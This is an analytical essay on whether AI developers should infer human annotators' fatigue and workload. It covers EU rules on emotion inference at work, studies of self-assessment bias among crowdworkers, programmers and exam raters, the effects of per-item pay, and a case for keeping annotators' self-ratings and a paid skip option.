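AI developers have good reasons to monitor annotation, since bad labels are hard to spot and tired annotators may not realise how much worse their work has become. Those who do realise may not report their fatigue if they would lose paid hours by doing so.

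Workers object to monitoring partly on privacy grounds, but it can also measure the wrong thing. An annotator who stops to think about a difficult pair of answers is not typing or clicking. If software counts the pause as idleness, it rewards hurrying, which tends to make labels less reliable.

A wrong inference can also have severe consequences. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. Similar systems are spreading to other services, including translation. Workers can lose their income overnight when an app cuts off their access. An annotator who fears this has a reason to hide fatigue and keep up a steady pace, which makes self-ratings and activity records less informative.

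A developer can meet most of its needs by checking the labels with gold items and repeated pairs, which is less intrusive than inferring whether a particular annotator is tired.

### What EU law allows platforms to infer

Two European Union laws limit what software may infer about workers, and they differ on fatigue. The AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines confine the ban to inferences from biometric data, which can include facial expressions and typing rhythm but not the content of what someone writes. Under the Act's preamble, emotions include happiness, anger and shame but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. The preamble therefore excludes, for example, systems that detect fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

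Systems that assign tasks based on a worker's individual behaviour, or that monitor performance, can still count as high-risk under the Act. That classification brings other obligations but does not ban the systems.

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further for people who work through digital platforms. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state", or to infer that state or the worker's health from personal data. The article makes no exception for workers who consent.

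The directive covers processing as well as inference, so it may apply to self-ratings such as the frustration scale in NASA-TLX. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply to an annotation platform, though courts have not yet settled the unclear cases.

| Practice | AI Act's ban on inferring emotions | Article 7 of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring frustration from faces or typing rhythm | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned |
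| Inferring fatigue from eye movements | Probably outside the ban | Unclear: fatigue could count as a psychological state or as health |
| Assigning items by self-rated frustration | Outside the ban, because the person reports the emotion | Probably banned |
| Assigning items by accuracy on gold items | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

The directive covers platform work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. It does not protect annotators in Kenya or the Philippines, even if they label data for a European developer.

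Its protection is also incomplete within the EU. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. The AI Act is a regulation, so its ban applies in every member state without national legislation.

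The directive also gives workers rights over how software assigns their work. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. An annotator who suddenly received only the hardest items, or none, might use these rights to find out why.

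Platforms that employ their workers must also assess whether automated systems endanger those workers' mental health, for example by putting them under undue pressure. They will have to do this without software that tracks each person's psychological state, but they can examine working hours, breaks, item difficulty and the pace the software sets, and discuss the results with workers' representatives.

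## Which biases carry over from trainees to annotators

The case for letting software override annotators' self-ratings rests on four premises:

1. Self-ratings err in known directions.
2. The causes of those errors are present in annotation.
3. Developers would act on the ratings, so the errors would do damage.
4. Developers have a better reference than the self-rating.

The conclusion that inferred workload should set the difficulty of annotators' work depends on all four premises. For example, if developers ignore annotators' self-reported workload ratings, errors in those ratings are harmless. And if there is no better reference, a model can only learn from the ratings it is meant to replace.

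### How well workers judge themselves

Paid workers misjudge their performance much as students do. Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, gave logic questions to 2,000 people on CrowdFlower, a site that paid people for small online tasks. Each person answered 15 questions from a single grade level, between grade 5 and grade 12, and then estimated their score and rank. Among those who passed the attention checks, the bottom quarter overrated themselves by about 30 percentile points on average, and the top quarter underrated themselves by about four. On the harder tests, even the top quarter moved towards overrating themselves, as the hard-easy effect predicts.

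Gadiraju concludes that workers often take on tasks beyond their competence, although they want to protect their reputations. That is plausible, but convenience could also explain their choices of task. Earlier research cited in the thesis found that workers mostly choose from the first page or two of the task list.

The 30-point figure also has a statistical weakness, because the same test both sorted people into quarters and supplied the scores they were estimating. Bad luck on the test would put someone in a lower quarter and make their estimate look too high. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl avoided this problem in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*. They asked 104 professional programmers to estimate how long nine tasks would take, then had them do the five smaller ones. When they analysed the estimates for a task, they measured skill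 only on other tasks.

| Programmers, by measured skill | Average estimate, large tasks | Average estimate, small tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 43 hours | 278 minutes |
| Second quarter | 95 hours | 143 minutes |
| Third quarter | 107 hours | 128 minutes |
| Highest quarter | 66 hours | 112 minutes |

The least skilled programmers gave the lowest estimates for large tasks and the highest for small ones. Nobody in the study completed the large tasks, so the researchers compared those estimates with what other developers had needed or predicted. The least skilled estimated 40 hours for one web system that had taken other companies a median of 215. They estimated 45 hours for another, close to other developers' typical estimate of 40, so they tended to be over-optimistic about large tasks but were not always.

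Errors in time estimates are easier to check on small tasks. Nearly everyone managed to add a feature to a program for a coffee machine, and most took 10 to 16 minutes. The least skilled quarter overestimated the time by a median of 464 minutes, and the most skilled quarter by 48. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that less skilled programmers missed how simple the task was because it came with 310 lines of code to read.

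An inexperienced annotator might similarly underrate the difficulty of judging a polished answer with a hidden error, and overrate that of a simple comparison that comes with ten pages of guidelines. To correct these ratings in the right direction, a system would need to account for the item's actual difficulty as well as the annotator's inexperience, and language models estimate item difficulty poorly.

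These two studies support the first premise for self-rated skill and time estimates, but neither measured workload. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) did measure it. People trying out a research tool rated labelling posts as the heaviest of four tasks on NASA-TLX. They were not paid annotators, and their ratings show only that labelling felt heavier than setting up a project or a search. Nobody seems to have tested whether paid annotators rate their workload too high or too low.

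### Whether annotation has the same causes

Annotators clearly face several causes of error, including items of very different lengths, news that they failed gold items and, where software routes the work, long runs of hard items.

The bias that Szczepaniak and colleagues reported may reverse in annotators. Their players seemed too cautious when they combined cubes with arithmetic, two tasks that draw on largely different mental resources. An annotator who checks two long answers against written guidelines is constantly reading, remembering and comparing text. Yeh and Wickens's theory predicts that people underrate the difficulty added by tasks that compete for the same resource. The annotator's difficulty rating could therefore be too low where the player's was too high, and a system that pushed the annotator harder would make things worse.

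Developers ask about fatigue more than any other cause, and the best evidence on it comes from people who score exams. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of spoken answers from the TOEFL, an English test. They worked under four combinations of shift length and session length, and 5,446 of the answers had known correct scores. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. Raters did best on a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

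A much larger study, Palermo's (2022) *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, found no general decline in accuracy as the days passed, although individuals varied considerably from one day to the next. It analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 people gave to written answers with known scores during real exam marking. Evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters, but different people may have worked each shift. The two studies are compatible because Palermo tracked accuracy by day, not by hour, so raters could tire every afternoon and recover every night without producing a trend.

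The exam raters also had better conditions than many annotators get. They had to pass a qualifying test, and team leaders monitored them with checked answers and gave them feedback. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a less supervised project, in which three students labelled tweets in the southern African language Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Over seven batches, a chance-corrected measure of agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. With five labels, that means two students agreed on about 94 percent of tweets in the first batch and 68 percent in the last.

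Some of the decline looks like fatigue. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. But the later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines. Timing mattered too, since agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The students could not see one another's labels, but they could have talked while working on the same tweets. If they did, the early agreement was inflated, and the drop in agreement overstates the deterioration. With only three annotators, it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to fatigue.

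None of this establishes that annotators fail to notice their fatigue and so give misleading self-ratings. *Fatigue in Testing and Other Mental Tasks*, a 1966 literature survey, concluded that people often feel worse as mental work goes on without necessarily producing less or worse work. The sleep experiments instead suggested that people understate their impairment. That assumption might therefore be right for an annotator in a second week of short nights but wrong for one in a fifth hour of comparisons.

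### What pay does to an honest answer

Research on self-ratings mostly assumes that people are trying to answer honestly. The players in the cube game had no reason to answer dishonestly, since they did not know that their ratings could change the speed. Annotators will work out that their ratings affect the difficulty of their tasks, which may give them a reason to misreport their workload.

Suppose a platform pays 50 cents an item, and an annotator can finish 30 short comparisons an hour, earning $15, or ten long ones, earning $5. If calling an item too difficult leads to shorter items, the annotator has a reason to exaggerate its difficulty. The same annotator has a reason to deny fatigue if admitting it could end the shift. The direction of the error then depends on how the platform uses the answer, so it cannot be predicted from findings on trainees.

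Annotators are commonly paid a flat rate per item. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, this encourages speed over accuracy and can leave slower or more careful people with very low hourly earnings. The review also links long sessions without breaks to fatigue and more variable answers. The annotators with the highest workload may therefore be the least able to risk losing pay by reporting it.

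Fear of dismissal also leads annotators to answer questions about fatigue dishonestly. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) surveyed content moderators and other data workers at outsourcing companies. Of the 63 who answered the relevant question, 82.5 percent reported fear of reprisal for speaking up, and 74.6 percent reported sudden contract terminations. A union helped design the survey, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true share who feared reprisal were half as large, many workers would answer dishonestly if their employer asked about fatigue.

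Employers can make it less risky for annotators to admit they are tired. For example, Wang and colleagues report that Translated, which supplied some of their annotators, ensured that active annotators earned at least the local minimum wage and could appeal against bad ratings.

Economists have also designed payments that reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. This might work for asking annotators how hard an item was, because several of them can see the same item, but it would not work for asking how tired they are, because no other annotator has that information.

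### Whether developers would act on the ratings

Developers currently mostly don't use annotators' workload or fatigue ratings to assign work. Mortágua's proposed system does assign items by fatigue, but only simulated annotators have used it. The third premise therefore describes a possible practice more than a current one.

The closest real example is selecting workers by self-assessment. In an experiment by Gadiraju, 300 people labelled the sentiment of five practice tweets. A typical screening rule would admit anyone who got at least four right, which 110 people did. The new rule also required them to guess their own score to within one, and 70 passed. Fifty of these then labelled 30 more tweets and got about 94 percent right, compared with 78 percent for 50 other people who had passed only the typical rule.

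The 40 people removed by the new rule must all have underestimated their scores, so the rule cannot have worked by removing overconfident people. Someone who scored four out of five could overestimate by one at most, which the rule allowed, and someone who scored five could not overestimate at all. Some of those removed may have guessed, known they were guessing, and been lucky. With three options per tweet, a person who picks at random will get at least four out of five right about 4.5 percent of the time, and has good reason to report a low score. If that happened, the self-rating was a better guide to the person's ability than the test result.

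The size of the gain is uncertain. The people selected by the new rule had to wait for an invitation and come back, while the others started at once. The thesis acknowledges that the first group may therefore have been more diligent. A second experiment avoided that problem by letting all 100 participants continue, whatever their result. They checked car advertisements for undeclared damage and false mileage. The 64 people who passed the usual test got 84 percent right afterwards, and the 49 of them who also judged their own score accurately got 90 percent.

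If those averages are right, the other 15 got only about 66 percent right. The published spread of scores is too small for a gap that wide, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Another drawback is that the rule rejected more than a third of the people who had passed the usual test in the first experiment and nearly a quarter in the second.

### Whether there is anything better

In some annotation work, answers have known scores, so developers can measure raters' accuracy directly. Palermo found that results on the qualifying test predicted raters' later accuracy, while their education and experience did not. To find out whether someone can judge medical answers, a developer should test them on medical answers that experts have already judged.

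Preference labels often can't be scored as right or wrong. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, so there may be no single correct choice. Two annotators can disagree about such a pair without either making a mistake, and a fall in agreement need not mean overload. A model that infers workload would then have no errors to learn from. Its developers could train it on self-ratings, which it was meant to improve on, or on agreement with other annotators, which would teach it to treat unusual opinions as a sign of overload.

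Timing is the easiest signal for platforms to collect, but it has a mixed record. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of the change came before agreement fell, and speed did not predict which tweets the students disagreed about. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on how people correct AI suggestions, reports almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but people who took longer were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other differences between them.

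Other people's judgements aren't reliably better than self-ratings. Jørgensen and colleagues compared several ways of picking the more skilled of two programmers. Comparing the programmers' self-rated skill gave the correct answer 65 percent of the time, while comparing their employers' grades, which set the rates that clients paid, did so only 57 percent of the time.

Part of the difficulty is that companies cannot see how much effort annotators make. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats effort as the annotators' choice and proposes using gold items to estimate and reward it. That would help if annotators were not trying as hard as they could. But in *Bias in the Loop*, paying for performance did not make annotators more accurate, possibly because they were already doing their best on a hard task.

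The fourth premise therefore holds for competence on tasks with known answers, but mostly fails for a person's workload from one preference label to the next. Adaptive difficulty needs the premise to hold for workload, so the argument does not show that inferred workload should set the difficulty of annotators' tasks. It better supports testing annotators before they start and limiting session length, neither of which requires estimating their mental state.

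### What an extra error costs

Even an accurate model of spare capacity would not be enough to decide how hard to make a task, because mistakes matter more in annotation than in training. When players in the cube game also did arithmetic, they hit 93.3 percent of cubes under their own control and 89.7 percent under the model's. That drop may be acceptable for a trainee, who gets practice at a higher speed. If annotators made errors at the same rates, a thousand labels would contain 103 errors instead of 67, an increase of about half.

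The model made the game faster, but the extra labels might not make up for the extra errors. At the final speeds, about 69 cubes a minute appeared under the model and 61 under the players' own control. At the average hit rates, the faster game would produce roughly 62 right and seven wrong labels a minute, and the slower one 57 right and four wrong. Of the eight additional labels, about five would be right and three wrong, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

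They would not pay for themselves even if the errors were pure noise. When people are almost evenly divided between two answers, and each label has a probability *p* of recording the annotator's real preference,

information from *n* labels ∝ *n* × (2*p* − 1)²

For the faster game this is 69 × 0.794², or about 43.5, and for the slower one it is 61 × 0.866², or about 45.7. A developer who paid by the label would spend 13 percent more on the faster game and learn about 5 percent less. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain also pushes annotators towards one kind of answer, though nobody has yet shown this. If it does, collecting more labels would not remove the resulting error.

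This is an illustration and not a forecast. A cube disappears if the player is too slow, while an annotator can usually take longer. But the same reasoning applies to any choice between pushing and holding back. Suppose a harder item brings a gain of G if the annotator has capacity to spare and a loss of L if not. A system should assign it only if the probability of overload is below

G / (G + L)

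If the gain and the loss are equal, as they might be in a training game, the limit on the chance of error is 50 percent. If the harm from an unnoticed bad label is four times the benefit of a good one, the limit is 20 percent. The system would then need much stronger evidence before overruling someone who had asked for easier tasks.

A hard task can also make later work worse. After the logic test, Gadiraju asked people to give two pictures as many tags as possible. People who had taken the grade 5 test gave 1,267 tags for the first picture, and a group of similar size who had taken the grade 12 test gave 860. For the second picture, the totals were 784 and 692. People seem to have put less effort into the same tagging task after the harder test.

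Finally, a game can slow its cubes to make the task easier, but a platform cannot make two legal memos easier to compare. It can instead give the pair to someone else, split it into parts, or offer the annotator a break first. If software assigns one annotator more of the hard pairs, others get fewer, so an error in estimating one person's capacity changes the work of several.

### Six predictions

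The table gives six predictions about annotators. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each one is to be right.

| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who get only hard items will come to rate the same items as less demanding | Moderate, 65% | Ratings of a fixed set of items fall no further than in a group that kept a normal mix |
| Annotators paid per item will report less fatigue than annotators paid by the hour, if such reports can cost them work | High, 80% | With pay assigned at random and equal hours, the first group reports as much fatigue or more |
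| Annotators on flat pay per item will call more items difficult once they learn that this brings easier ones | Fairly high, 75% | Ratings do not rise among a random half who are told how the system works |
| A model trained on these ratings will correct neither the falling ratings of hard items nor the hidden fatigue | High, 85% | For annotators paid per item, its average estimate of fatigue is clearly above their own ratings |
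| The least accurate annotators will overrate their accuracy the most | High, 85% | Ranked on one set of gold items and questioned about another, they overrate themselves no more than the rest |
| Annotators who judge two qualities of a text at once will underrate the added difficulty | Low, 55% | They rate the double judgement as heavier than a single judgement on which they make as many errors |

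Testing the first prediction requires the comparison group because practice also lowers ratings. In the cube game, players' total NASA-TLX score for cubes with arithmetic fell by 8.5 points from the first round to the second, and practice was the only obvious difference between the rounds.

The predictions about pay are the most useful to test, because pay could bias annotators' reports in a direction not seen in trainees. They are also easy to test. A developer could randomly assign annotators to be paid by the hour or by the item, keep expected earnings equal, and ask both groups the same two questions about fatigue and difficulty. If both groups gave the same answers, the concern about incentives would seem exaggerated, and findings from trainees would be a better guide to annotators than they now appear.

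The bias might not affect the model in the fourth prediction if its developers trained it on something other than self-ratings, such as accuracy on gold items late in a shift. The same might be true if its inputs were unrelated to how people are paid and its training data came mostly from people paid by the hour. Neither case is likely on a platform where everyone works on the same terms.

### The case for keeping self-ratings

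A self-rating takes one question and a few seconds. It needs no eye tracker, and annotators know exactly what they have told the platform. They can also leave the question blank, but they can't easily stop their pupils from widening. The option to decline means little if a blank answer counts against the worker, and in the EU, consent may not make it lawful to process answers about a worker's psychological state. Asking about the item instead ("Was this too hard to judge?") gives the developer much of the information it needs without asking about the worker.

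Most importantly, a self-rating can let a person stop. This protects the labels as well as the annotator, because someone who has to choose between two answers they can't judge will produce a guess that looks like any other label. The exam raters in Palermo's study could pass a puzzling answer to their team leader with a note, so the exam did not have to rely on a guess.

Many annotators have limited freedom to leave a task. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) covers people who label harmful content, and these workers worried that leaving a task would cost them pay or damage their reputation. Several thought they should at least be paid for the part they had completed. One task designer agreed that partial payment was reasonable and would still want to use the unfinished work. Some designers, however, feared that raising pay would draw people into tasks they would otherwise avoid.

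A workable skip option would pay annotators for the time they spend on skipped items and keep skips out of their quality scores. Some people would abuse it, particularly if they are paid by the item and the next one might be shorter. The developer can check for this by mixing a random sample of skipped items with ordinary ones and sending them to other annotators, who don't know which are which. If these annotators agree about the skipped items as often as they do about the rest, the first annotator may need training, a break or a different subject. If they disagree much more about the skipped items, the first annotator was right that those items were hard to judge.
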